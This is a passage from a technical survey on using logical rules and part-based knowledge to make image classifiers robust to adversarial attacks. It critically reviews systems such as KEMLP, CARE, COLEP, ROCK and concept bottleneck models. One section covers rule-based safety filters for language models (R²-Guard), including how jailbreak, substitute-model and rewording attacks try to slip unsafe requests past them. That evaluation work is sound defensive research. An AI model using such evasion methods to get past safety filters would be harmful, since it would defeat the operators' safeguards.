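where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. KEMLP learns the weights w and the constants b_o from data. An implication A ⇒ B is false only when A is true and B is false, so a rule whose condition does not apply counts as satisfied.

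Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign so that the main classifier outputs "speed limit". The octagon detector still responds, and the detector for round borders does not. In this illustration, the main classifier and the rule "octagon ⇒ stop" each have a weight of 2, and the rules "stop ⇒ octagon" and "speed limit ⇒ round" each have a weight of 1. The answer "stop" contradicts the classifier but satisfies all three rules, so it scores 4. The answer "speed limit" agrees with the classifier but satisfies only "stop ⇒ octagon", so it scores 3. The probability of a stop sign is therefore e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or about 0.73, and the rules override the classifier. The two broken rules provide a readable explanation for rejecting "speed limit". If the attack also stops the octagon detector from responding, "stop" scores 3 and "speed limit" scores 5, and the probability of a stop sign drops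 to 0.12.

Gürel and colleagues' system covers 12 German signs with 12 rules of each kind and 18 auxiliary networks. An older image-processing algorithm called GrabCut first cuts the sign out of the background. The border detectors then receive only the border pixels, and the content detectors only the outlines of whatever is inside. Each detector therefore works from a different input than the main classifier, with much less information in it.

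The main classifier is almost perfect on unaltered images, so learning the weights by ordinary training would give it all the influence and make the rules useless. Gürel and colleagues therefore corrupted its answer at random in a chosen fraction of the training examples, which forced the system to give some weight to the detectors.

### When weak detectors help

Gürel and colleagues also proved a condition under which the combined system beats its main classifier. Suppose there are n permissive and n preventative detectors. A permissive detector's truth rate α is how often it responds when the class is present, and its false rate ε is how often it responds when the class is absent. For a preventative detector, α is how often it stays silent when the class is absent, and ε how often it stays silent when the class is present. All these rates can differ between unaltered and attacked inputs,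 which the subscript D distinguishes. Define

γ_D = (1/(n+1)) · min( α\*_D − ½ + Σ α_k,D − Σ ε_k′,D ),

where α\*_D is the main classifier's accuracy on inputs of type D. The minimum is over two cases. When the class is present, the first sum runs over the permissive detectors and the second over the preventative ones, and when it is absent they swap. If

γ_D > √( (4/(n+1)) · ln(1/(1 − α\*)) )

for both types of input, where α\* is the main classifier's average accuracy over them, then KEMLP is more accurate on average than the main classifier.

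Suppose there are equal numbers of unaltered and attacked inputs, and the main classifier is right on every unaltered one and wrong on every attacked one. If every detector has a truth rate of 0.8 and a false rate of 0.2, the condition holds once there are 11 detectors of each kind. Fewer may be enough, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The road-sign system has only one rule of each kind per sign, so the evidence for it comes more from experiments than from this theorem.

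The theorem also assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true class. This is doubtful during an attack, because every detector receives the same altered image and an attacker can look for an alteration that makes them fail together.

### Twelve road signs under attack

The experiment used 14,880 training and 3,888 test images, each 32 pixels square. For the physical attack, Gürel and colleagues digitally placed stickers from an earlier study on 40 stop signs. The bounded attacks were standard L-infinity attacks. The "unforeseen" attacks used patterns that adversarial training had not prepared the main classifier for, such as fog or compression errors, and optimised them against that classifier. The natural corruptions were not optimised against any classifier. The table gives accuracy for an ordinary main classifier and for one adversarially trained at 8/255.

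| Test | Ordinary classifier | With rules | Adversarially trained classifier | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.4% | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Stickers on 40 stop signs | 5.0% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 90.0% |
| Bounded attack, 8/255 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Bounded attack, 32/255 | 3.6% | 26.1% | 13.0% | 30.6% |
| Optimised fog | 34.2% | 62.8% | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Optimised compression errors | 27.0% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 68.7% |
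| Natural fog | 76.2% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 67.4% |
| Natural loss of contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% | 32.0% | 66.7% |

The rules helped against every attack and corruption shown, and they lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy on unaltered images by only about one point. Under the 8/255 attack, the ordinary classifier with rules did as well as adversarial training alone, and it was more accurate on unaltered images. Adding the rules to adversarial training recovered some of the accuracy lost on those images. Unlike adversarial training, the rules also worked against types of attack that nobody had prepared for.

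The attacks in the table, however, all targeted the main classifier, not the detectors. For the bounded and unforeseen attacks, Gürel and colleagues had corrupted 80% of the main classifier's answers while learning the weights. The system had probably learned to rely mostly on its detectors, so these attacks targeted the part it relied on least. Accuracy still fell from 98.3% to 71.8% at 8/255 and to 26.1% at 32/255. The attacks seem to have misled many detectors without targeting them, and attacks that did target them would presumably mislead more.

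The fraction of corrupted answers also varied between tests. Gürel and colleagues tried eleven values and reported results for the best one in each test, which was 80% for the bounded and unforeseen attacks, 40% for the stickers and 20% for natural corruptions. A car would have to use one setting for all of these. They also found consistent gains with the fraction fixed at 50%, so the choice affects how large the improvement is more than whether there is one.

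A standard attack on the whole KEMLP system was not possible because some of its processing steps have no usable gradient. Gürel and colleagues instead trained a single substitute network to imitate the system's answers, and attacked the substitute. Under this attack at 8/255, the ordinary classifier scored 60.5% alone and 76.2% with rules. They took this as a sign that the rules do more than mask gradients. But the substitute attack was weak, since a direct attack lowers the same classifier's score to 43.1%. It also left the rules little room to improve an adversarially trained classifier, which scored 87.1% alone and 89.4% with them. The experiment does not test KEMLP against a fully informed attacker, who could try replacing the steps that lack gradients with smooth approximations.

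The sticker result is the easiest to explain, because stickers on the face of a sign leave its outline visible, and the octagon detector examines the outline. However, the test had 40 images, so each one shifts the result by 2.5 percentage points. The stickers also came from an attack on the main classifier, and an attacker who knew about the detector could cover the sign's corners.

### Guarantees for the whole system

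A mathematical guarantee would settle whether an attacker can fool the classifier and its detectors together, at least for changes below some size. The work on guarantees uses Markov logic networks, a general way of attaching weights to logical rules. Such a network considers every possible combination of true and false for the statements involved. Each combination is a "possible world", and its probability is proportional to

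exp( sum of the weights of the rules that hold in it ).

The probability of an answer is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. With n statements there are 2ⁿ worlds, so the amount of computation grows quickly as n increases.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, defined such a system as robust if every input change of length at most C_I moves the probability of the final answer by at most C_E. Proving this takes two stages. Existing methods bound how far the change can move each detector's output, and a new calculation then bounds how far those movements can shift the answer once the rules are applied. They proved that the second stage is in general at least as hard as summing over all possible worlds, a problem with no known efficient method. Given a way to compute that sum, however, they could find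 bounds for Markov logic networks and some other reasoning models.

On images of primates, with rules that placed each species in its wider group, certified robustness exceeded 50% when an L2 change of up to 0.5 affected half of the detectors. On stock-market news, it was close to 100% even when every detector was attacked, provided that the attack moved each detector's confidence by at most 0.5. Both threat models restrict the attacker in unusual ways. In the image test, the attack affected only a random half of the detectors, although an altered photograph would reach all of them. In the news test, the limit applied to each detector's confidence rather than to the changes an attacker could make to the text.

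Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, avoided the restriction by certifying the complete system as if it were a single classifier. They used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, then no change with an L2 length below

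R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.64. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the attacker knows, so it holds even for someone who has every rule and attacks all the detectors at once.

CARE also makes the reasoning cheaper. It trains a network whose connections follow the rules to approximate the sum over possible worlds, and the cost then grows in proportion to the number of rules. Its certified accuracy, the share of inputs that it classifies correctly with a guarantee, exceeded that of the best earlier methods on four tasks:

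- On photographs of animals, with rules such as "panda ⇒ furry", it rose from 36.0% to 61.8% at an L2 radius of 2.0.
- On images of words, with rules for the letter in each position of each known word, it rose from 24.8% to 73.6% at a radius of 0.5.
- On malicious PDF files, it rose from 22.6% to 54.5% when the attacker could change up to seven features.
- On road signs, it rose from 83.3% to 84.4% at a radius of 0.4.

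The large gains are the best evidence in this line of work that rules can add real robustness, because a better attack cannot undo them. Their size seems to depend on how much information the rules add to what a single classifier already gets from the image. A list of known words rules out nearly every wrong combination of letters. Road signs, the task that inspired the method, are simple enough for a smoothed classifier to do well without rules, and the gain there is about one point.

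The radii are still modest, and the 0.4 for road signs is below even the usual L2 limit of 0.5. The guarantees also cover only changes to the input, so they would not help against a backdoor planted in the detectors' training data.

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applies the same combination of detectors and rules to conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of labels instead of one. If new inputs resemble the examples used for calibration, the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An attack breaks that condition, so COLEP calibrates on the worst scores that any L2 change up to a limit δ could cause. This keeps the probability at or above the chosen level for every permitted change.

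Their example also gives a sense of how much a single rule can do. An attacker makes the main classifier see a stop sign in a speed-limit sign with probability 0.9, but the octagon detector correctly gives 0. Under the rule "stop ⇒ octagon" with weight w, the corrected probability of a stop sign is

0.9 / (0.1·eʷ + 0.9).

With w = 1.5, the weight used in the experiments, this comes to 0.67. The rule makes the wrong answer less probable, but overturning it would take a weight above 2.2 or help from other rules. The reduction is more useful when the model returns a set of labels, because it makes the set more likely to include the true one.

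Kang and colleagues tested COLEP on road signs, CIFAR-10 and animals, with between 28 and 187 rules. It guaranteed higher coverage than a smoothed predictor without rules at every perturbation limit tested, and the gap was large at the hardest setting, δ = 0.5. They also ran an adaptive attack through the complete system, including the rules, at δ = 0.25. COLEP's sets still contained the true label more than 90% of the time, while ordinary conformal prediction's sets did not. This is a much fairer test than KEMLP's, although coverage is easier to achieve than accuracy because a set can include more labels.

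### Sign rules in the training loss

KEMLP and its successors consult their rules on every image. In January 2026, Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, put sign rules into training instead. Their network predicts one of the 43 signs in the full German dataset, and from the same internal features it also predicts attributes such as shape, colour and type of icon. A table lists the attributes that each sign should have. The rules enter through a penalty of −log T, where

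T = min( ∏ⱼ pⱼ^(wⱼ) / p_class , 1 ).

Here p_class is the probability of the sign and each pⱼ is the probability of one of its required attributes. If the network gives "stop" 0.9, "octagon" 0.9 and "red" 0.5, and the weights are all 1, then T is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.69. The penalty is zero when the attributes together are as probable as the sign. A second penalty encourages the network to spread its confidence over signs with the same attributes.

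The table shows accuracy under no attack, a one-step attack and an iterated attack, both limited to 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | Iterated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.67% | 36.70% | 25.50% |
| Rules only | 97.90% | 38.30% | 19.90% |
| Adversarial, one-step | 96.50% | 45.00% | 35.00% |
| Adversarial, iterated | 4.50% | 43.60% | 38.65% |
| Adversarial, one-step, with rules | 98.20% | 63.10% | 42.68% |
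| Adversarial, iterated, with rules | 98.50% | 65.75% | 56.00% |

NeuroShield's main claim is a gain of 17.35 points over adversarial training, from 38.65% to 56.00%. But the adversarially trained baseline classifies only 4.5% of unaltered images correctly, about twice what random guessing would give. Because an attacker can leave an image unaltered, the baseline's true robust accuracy cannot exceed 4.5%, despite the reported 38.65%. A variant that also trained on unaltered images classified only 7.0% of them correctly. Adversarial training does not normally reduce accuracy on road signs this much. KEMLP's version, at the same limit and on 12 of the signs, kept 93.7% accuracy. The baseline's low accuracy is more likely to come from a fault in its training or evaluation than from a weakness that rules can repair.

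The comparison with one-step adversarial training is sounder, and there the rules raised accuracy under the iterated attack from 35.00% to 42.68%. The attack may still have been too weak. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues do not give its number of steps, and they report no AutoAttack or adaptive results. Training a network to spread its confidence can also mask gradients, so a thorough attack is especially important here. The researchers also compare NeuroShield with transformer networks, but they took the transformer figures from an earlier publication instead of running the same attack on all the models.

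The clearest result is that rules without adversarial training scored 19.90%, compared with 25.50% for an ordinary network. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues conclude that the logic alone is not enough. This makes sense because the attributes and the sign come from the same features, so a change that corrupts the features can corrupt both.

### Rules for language-model filters

Companies that run language models often place a filter before or after the model to estimate the probability that a request or an answer is unsafe. Most such filters learn from labelled examples. People try to get past them with jailbreaks, prompts worded or altered to defeat safeguards. Kang and Li (2024) argued in *R²-Guard* that learned filters treat categories of harm as unrelated, although a text that gives instructions for self-harm is also about self-harm.

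R²-Guard takes the place of the sign detectors with existing learned filters, which give a probability for each category and for "unsafe" overall. Direct rules link a category to the verdict ("self-harm ⇒ unsafe"), and indirect rules link categories to each other ("self-harm instructions ⇒ self-harm"). A Markov logic network then weighs each possible world μ by

F(μ) = ∏ᵢ ( pᵢμᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ) ) · exp( Σₖ wₖ·1[rule k holds in μ] ).

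The product measures how well the world fits the learned filters, and the exponential measures how well it fits the rules. Suppose the filters assign a probability of 0.6 to "self-harm" and 0.48 to "unsafe", just below the usual threshold of 0.5. A rule "self-harm ⇒ unsafe" with weight 2 multiplies the score of every world except the one in which the text concerns self-harm and is safe by about 7.4. The probability of "unsafe" rises to 0.66, so the filter blocks the text.

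Kang and Li cut the calculation time to 6% of the original, with similar accuracy, by grouping related categories and reasoning about one group at a time. They could also learn the weights from simulated probabilities, without labelled texts, and this worked about as well as learning them from real data. An operator can add a new category by supplying a detector and its rules, without retraining the rest. Somebody still has to train the new detector, so the system can't learn a category from a description alone.

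On six collections that mix safe and unsafe texts, R²-Guard had an average score of 0.869, where 1 means that a filter ranks every unsafe text above every safe one. LlamaGuard, a widely used learned filter from Meta, scored 0.772. An ensemble that used the same learned filters as R²-Guard, but took the highest probability from any category instead of reasoning with logic rules, scored 0.816. The reasoning therefore accounts for about half of the improvement over LlamaGuard, and the extra filters account for the rest.

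The results against jailbreaks look stronger. Under several automated attacks, R²-Guard detected 98.7% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 74.7% for the ensemble and 61.9% for LlamaGuard. But these tests contained only unsafe requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Some of R²-Guard's advantage may come from being stricter at the 0.5 threshold, since a direct rule with a positive weight can only raise the probability of "unsafe". Even before any attack, R²-Guard flagged every request, while the ensemble flagged 88.3%. R²-Guard also separates safe from unsafe texts better on the mixed collections, but those contain no attacks. A test that mixed attacked requests with harmless ones would show how many false alarms come with the robustness.

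As with KEMLP, the attack that came closest to targeting the whole system used a substitute, in this case a small language model trained to imitate R²-Guard. It reduced detection only to 97.3%. Attacks in which another language model rewords the request reduced detection further, although R²-Guard still outperformed the other filters. Kang and Li explain part of this drop by noting that rewording may make a request less harmful, as when a gun becomes a water gun.

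Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, later trained a filter to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, using 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps. Over 13 benchmarks, its largest version beat LLaMA Guard 3, a successor to LlamaGuard, by an average of 20.84% in F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. This headline comparison did not include R²-Guard, so it does not show which approach is better. The result does weaken the argument that filters need hand-written logic to reason about harm. Explicit rules still offer a verdict that follows from stated weights by a fixed calculation, whereas the reasons a network writes may not be what produced its answer.

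### Fooled detectors, spreading errors and missing rules

An attacker can change KEMLP's answer by causing just enough error to tip the weighted sum, and in the earlier example silencing one detector was enough. This weakens the usual argument for all these systems, which is that an attacker must fool many networks and also make their errors agree. For small changes, the guarantees of CARE and COLEP hold even if every component is attacked. Whether the systems can withstand such an attack with larger changes remains an open question. More tests by other researchers would help, since Bo Li is a co-author of KEMLP, all three certified systems and R²-Guard.

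Rules can also make an attack worse, because even a true rule can spread an error from one input to another. *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) gives an example with pictures of two handwritten digits, each between 1 and 4, that must add up to 5. The true digits are 1 and 4. A network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct digit in the first picture, but its probabilities for the second are almost even, with 4 slightly ahead. Without an attack, the rule helps by raising the probability of the correct pair from about 0.23 to 0.9. Suppose an attacker alters only the first picture, so that the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to 2. Without the rule, the system outputs 2 and 4 and gets one digit wrong. With the rule, the pair must add up to 5, so the system outputs 2 and 3 and gets both wrong.

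The outcome depends on which network is more confident. If the network had been 97% sure of the 4, with 1% for each of the other digits, the same rule would have restored the correct pair with a probability of about 0.92. Rules pass information from confident detectors to uncertain ones, which is risky because adversarial examples often make a network confidently wrong. Weighted rules reduce this effect because the system can break a rule and take a penalty. Teso concludes that the complete system needs protection, including the probabilities in its reasoning part, and that making one network robust is not enough. He adds that knowing the rules might help an attacker find the smallest change that alters a chosen output.

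Someone has to write the rules and supply the detectors. Gürel and colleagues restricted KEMLP to 12 signs because covering all 43 would have needed many more detectors and "a heavy engineering workload". The signs they chose vary in appearance, which makes them easier to tell apart by simple features. There is less work when the knowledge is already recorded. CARE took its animal rules from existing lists of attributes and from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and NeuroShield covers all 43 signs with lookup tables. Fields without such records, or with loosely defined categories, would take more work.

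Written rules can also be wrong. As an example of a rule for the German signs, Kang and colleagues state that speed-limit signs are square. American ones are rectangular, but German ones are round. A rule like that would count against the correct answer on every German speed-limit sign, with or without an attacker. But because the rule is written down, a reader can spot the mistake.

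## Recognising objects by their parts and surroundings

Unlike road signs, most objects have no written specifications, but nearly all have parts and most appear in familiar surroundings. According to recognition-by-components, a theory from cognitive psychology, people identify an object by dividing it into its main parts and noting how they fit together. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents ROCK, an image classifier based on this theory.

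### Parts and the links between them

ROCK begins with a segmentation network, which assigns every position in an image either to a part, such as "bird head" or "cat leg", or to the background. For each category, it then keeps the largest connected patch of each part and checks which patches touch. A short list of linkage rules, taken from common knowledge, states which parts should touch. A bird's torso, for example, should connect to its head and legs. The score of category c is

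S_c = Σᵣ Nᵣ · 1[link r is present] · Pᵣ / Σᵣ Nᵣ,

where both sums run over the rules for that category. Pᵣ is the network's confidence in the category's parts, added up over all positions in the two linked patches. Nᵣ is the number of times the link occurs in the training set, so common links count for more. The category with the highest score wins.

For example, suppose a bird has two rules, and the head–torso link occurs 80 times in the training set and the torso–leg link 40 times. If P is 60 for the first and 45 for the second, the bird scores (80 · 60 + 40 · 45)/120 = 55. An attack that detaches the legs lowers this to 40, which still beats a cat with a score of 30. An attack that detaches the head lowers it to 15, so ROCK chooses the cat instead. ROCK can therefore still answer correctly after losing a minor link, and the links it found explain its answer in a readable form. But it uses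 one network to find all the parts, whereas the road-sign system used a separate network for each feature.

The linkage check gives a yes-or-no answer about whether two patches touch, which provides no usable gradient, so Li, Wang and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks. Four made the segmentation network mislabel the parts in different ways, and the fifth ignored the linkage check and attacked the rest of the score. They also ran AutoAttack with gradients from the strongest of the five. On photographs of ten kinds of object, ROCK kept 23.3% accuracy against changes of 1/255, compared with 2.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Both were about 80% accurate on unaltered images. However, 1/255 is an eighth of the usual limit, and ROCK's accuracy fell to 5.7% at 2/255.

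Combined with a strong form of adversarial training, ROCK reached 31.7% at the full 8/255, compared with 26.3% for ResNet-50 trained the same way. On a harder set of 125 categories, the figures were 17.3% and 11.5%. Recognising parts made adversarial training more effective but was far from a substitute for it.

The evidence that the linkage rules add robustness is weaker. Under a gradient attack at 1/255, the full ROCK system scored 28.2%, against 19.4% for a version that found parts but ignored the rules. The rules also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 84.8% to 80.7%. Because the rules are the step that blocks gradients, the higher score under attack may only mean that the attack failed to get past them. Li, Wang and colleagues also tried attacks that need no gradients, but one of these left ROCK with 52.3% accuracy at 8/255, more than twice its accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255,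 so it was too weak to settle the question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), two of whom co-wrote the ROCK paper, later warned in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that the linkage check may have led to an overestimate of ROCK's robustness.

### Part labels without linkage rules

In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) used parts to recognise objects, but without rules. Their segmentation network passes its output to a tiny classifier that does not receive the original image. In one version, the classifier receives only five numbers for each part: a confidence score, the two coordinates of its centre, and its approximate height and width. Every step has a gradient, so standard attacks work on the complete model. Attacks aimed specifically at the segmentation network were weaker than AutoAttack.

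The table shows accuracy for this version and for a ResNet-50, first on unaltered images and then under AutoAttack at 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between ordinary and robust accuracy.

| Task | Training | ResNet-50 | Part-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet, 11 broad classes | Standard adversarial | 74.7% / 37.7% | 86.5% / 39.2% |
| Cityscapes, people or vehicles | Standard adversarial | 79.5% / 68.4% | 94.2% / 69.9% |
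| PASCAL-Part, 5 classes | Standard adversarial | 47.1% / 37.8% | 52.2% / 38.5% |
| PartImageNet | TRADES | 90.6% / 7.7% | 90.8% / 24.1% |
| Cityscapes | TRADES | 96.7% / 52.5% | 97.1% / 63.0% |
| PASCAL-Part | TRADES | 80.2% / 12.6% | 88.5% / 29.5% |

In the first three rows, Sitawarin and colleagues chose part-based models about as robust as the ResNet-50, so the benefit appears in accuracy on unaltered images. In the last three, they aimed for similar or slightly higher accuracy on unaltered images, so the benefit appears mainly under attack. This is better evidence than ROCK's because the attack was at full strength and nothing obvious hindered it.

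Most of the benefit came from the part labels rather than the two-stage design. Without these labels, the same model scored 78.1% on unaltered PartImageNet images and 39.9% under attack, so the labels added 8.4 points on unaltered images and none under attack. *Feature Averaging* (2024) reports theory and experiments that also support using finer labels to improve robustness.

Outlining every wing and wheel by hand to make those labels is slow. Sitawarin and colleagues found that boxes around the parts worked nearly as well as outlines on two of the three datasets, but on PASCAL-Part they lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 11 points. Labels generated by another segmentation model could replace 90% of the hand-drawn ones with almost no loss in performance.

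### Part labels for all of ImageNet

Both studies used small sets of categories because few photographs had part labels. Li, Liu and colleagues removed that limit by labelling the parts in 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the work and drew most of the 406,364 part outlines. A network trained on these outlines then labelled the rest of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images.

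The gain was much smaller. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 67.1% on unaltered images and 38.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255. A two-stage part-based model like Sitawarin and colleagues' scored 67.3% and 38.7%, with more than twice as many parameters. The new model, MPM, scored 67.8% and 39.1%. The robust figures have a margin of error of up to half a point, so the benefit of using parts on the full task is about one point at best. Training on the hand-labelled parts alone, without the automatic labels, reduced robust accuracy to 33.0%.

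MPM did better against kinds of attack it had not been trained on, with 24.3% compared with 21.6% under an L2 attack. On ROCK's 125 categories, MPM reached 42.3% at 4/255 and ROCK reached 34.2%, but Li, Liu and colleagues caution that the two models were trained on different data.

MPM also loses the readable reasons. It is an ordinary ResNet-50 with small extra layers that predict parts during training and are then discarded, so the finished model does not name parts. Adding parts made its mistakes only slightly more like people's. A measure of how far the two coincide rose from 0.195 to 0.252 with adversarial training, and to 0.261 when parts were added. Adding part information to two existing few-shot learning methods raised their accuracy at telling apart five new categories from one example each, from 62.8% to 64.0% in one method and from 73.8% to 74.7% in the other.

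### One encoding for all three goals

Recognition as Part Composition (RPC), the one method that Mumuni and Mumuni credit with all three goals, needs no part labels. Mishra, Zhu and Saligrama (2022), in *Learning Compositional Representations for Effective Low-Shot Generalization*, trained a network to concentrate on a few small, separate regions of an image, such as a bird's head and breast. RPC describes each region as a mixture of prototypes, which are typical versions of that part learned from the training images. The description of part m is

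π_m = softmax(P_m z_m),

where z_m is a list of features from the region, P_m is a learned matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. With four parts and 16 prototypes for each, 64 numbers describe the whole image. Earlier models that built handwritten characters from pen strokes followed a similar idea but needed recordings of the strokes.

To learn a new category, RPC averages the descriptions of its few examples, then assigns a new image to the category with the nearest average. Given one photograph of each of five new bird species, it was correct 75.0% of the time, and given five of each, 89.6%. The best competing method reached 83.2% and 92.6%. In a zero-shot test that mixed familiar species with ones known only from lists of attributes, its accuracy was 74.6% on the familiar species and 59.2% on the others, after a correction for its bias towards familiar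 species. These results are respectable, and Mishra and colleagues say they were not trying to beat specialised methods.

In a test of the explanations on ten bird species, crowd workers who saw only the three parts RPC had picked out named the right species 94.2% of the time. They also matched birds to the right prototypes 93% to 97% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People can evidently recognise the parts, but a harder test would be whether the explanations help them notice that the model is wrong.

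The robustness claim is the weakest of the three because it relies entirely on the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. On birds, RPC kept 40% accuracy at ε = 0.2, while an ordinary network fell below 10%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this ε is 51/255, more than six times the usual limit, and RPC had no adversarial training. The best defended models lose much of their accuracy to far smaller changes, so RPC's score probably reflects a weak attack. The prototypes are meant to make each part's description almost discrete, which could leave the attack with little gradient to follow. An attack with many steps, or one designed around the prototypes, would test this.

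The three results also come from different versions of RPC. The crowd workers saw a model with three parts and five prototypes for each. The few-shot tests on birds used 256 prototypes for each part, too many for the compact vocabulary that Mishra and colleagues require of an explainable model.

### Objects that do not fit the scene

An object that doesn't fit its surroundings, such as a toothbrush beside a bus, is suspect even if it looks convincing. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses such mismatches to detect attacks. In one example, an attack makes the network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but the zebra crossing nearby still suggests a junction.

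Their system, SCEME, monitors an object detector that first proposes regions of an image and then classifies each one. SCEME connects every region to all the others and to the whole scene, and learns how this context should modify the region's features. The features and a record of the modification form the region's context profile. Each object category has its own autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder is trained on normal profiles from that category. If the detector reports a speed limit sign at a junction, the autoencoder for speed limit signs rebuilds the region's profile badly, because its training included few profiles from junctions. SCEME raises an alarm when the error exceeds a set threshold.

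On two large collections of everyday photographs, the detection score exceeded 0.95 in most cases, meaning a randomly chosen altered region had a larger error than a randomly chosen unaltered one more than 95% of the time. The score was 20% to 35% higher than for a method that ignored context. The attackers knew everything about the object detector, but they altered only one object or patch of background and did not target SCEME.

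LOGICDEF makes a similar check with readable rules. It represents a picture as a scene graph, which records objects and the relations between them, and reasons about the graph using learned rules and ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. In an example from Mumuni and Mumuni, it infers from the context that a misclassified object must be a train. Correcting an error is more useful than only flagging it, but one successful example is little evidence of robustness.

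Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, applied the idea to classifiers that give an image several labels at once. Their rules include "cat ⇒ animal", "motorbike ⇒ vehicle" and "vehicle ⇒ not animal". If f_A is the network's score for A, between 0 and 1, the penalty for breaking A ⇒ B is

f_A · (1 − f_B).

The classifier rejects an image if the weighted sum of its penalties exceeds a threshold. Suppose an attack on a photograph of a motorbike raises the score for "cat" to 0.9 but leaves "animal" at 0.2. The first rule then has a penalty of 0.9 · (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, and the classifier would probably reject the image. The penalties can also guide training on unlabelled images, which raised the classifier's F1 score on unattacked CIFAR-100 images from 59.3% to 64.0%.

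Melacci and colleagues tested the method on animals, CIFAR-100 and PASCAL-Part, counting a rejected attack as a success for the defence. Rejection substantially improved the results against attackers who did not know the rules. It worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the rules mostly tie each category to its parent group. An attack that pushes an image towards "tiger" can easily also push it towards "large carnivore", so the false labels are consistent with the rules.

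### Attackers who keep the scene consistent

An informed attacker can produce such agreement on purpose. Melacci and colleagues built this attack by adding the rule penalties to the quantity the attacker minimises. In the motorbike example, the attacker would also raise the "animal" score and lower the "vehicle" score. The attack always evades rejection if the permitted change is large enough. It also reduced accuracy much more than the uninformed attack did. The rules still had some value, since the animal classifier trained with them took larger changes to fool.

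Context checks on whole scenes have the same weakness. *ADC* (2021) presents attacks on object detectors that evade these checks, and *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) concerns attacks whose false labels remain consistent with a knowledge graph. An attacker who can alter every pixel can change the apparent surroundings along with the object. Context is probably a better defence against someone who can only put a sticker on a sign, because they can't change the surroundings, such as a zebra crossing.

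Melacci and colleagues reply that attackers will seldom know the defender's rules, and they leave open how hard it would be to infer them. This reply is somewhat convincing for a private set of rules about an unusual subject, but much less so for their own examples, because anyone can write down that cats are animals, and the CIFAR-100 groups are public. An attacker could also learn which objects usually appear together from the same kind of photographs that the defender used. The defender may still be able to keep the exact weights and threshold secret, but that only makes an attack harder.

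Rejecting suspicious images also means rejecting some genuine ones. Melacci and colleagues set their threshold to reject about 10% of genuine validation images. If one image in a thousand were an attack and the system caught 95% of attacks, it would raise about 105 false alarms for every attack it caught. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through. A context check is also most likely to reject real but rare scenes, such as a horse on a motorway, which are the ones a driver most needs to recognise.

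*Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes a concept bottleneck model that can identify errors in its own explanations. The model treats each predicted concept as true or false and uses logical rules to estimate how plausible the combination is.

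## Naming birds through named features: concept bottleneck models

Birdwatchers identify a species by features such as the colour of its wings and the shape of its beak. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built image classifiers that first predict such features, called concepts, and then compute the answer from those predictions alone. A person can therefore inspect the predicted concepts and change them. The part-based model MPM, by contrast, discards its part predictions after training.

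### Two stages and three ways to train them

The prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into k concept scores and f computes the answer from those scores. Koh and colleagues tested this on two tasks. One used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, which *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) groups into 28 properties such as wing colour. The other used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten graded features, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists assign the severity grade from these features, so the knee concepts nearly define the answer.

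There are three ways to train the two stages. Independent training fits g to the true concept labels and fits f separately, also on the true labels. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g actually produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where L_Y measures the error in the answer, L_C the error in each concept, and λ how much the concepts count. With a small λ, the network can bend the concepts to get better answers.

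| Training | Knee grade, typical error | Bird species correct | Bird concepts wrong | Species correct, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 3.4% | 51.8% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 3.4% | 50.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 3.1% | 51.8% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% | 9.3% | 37.3% |

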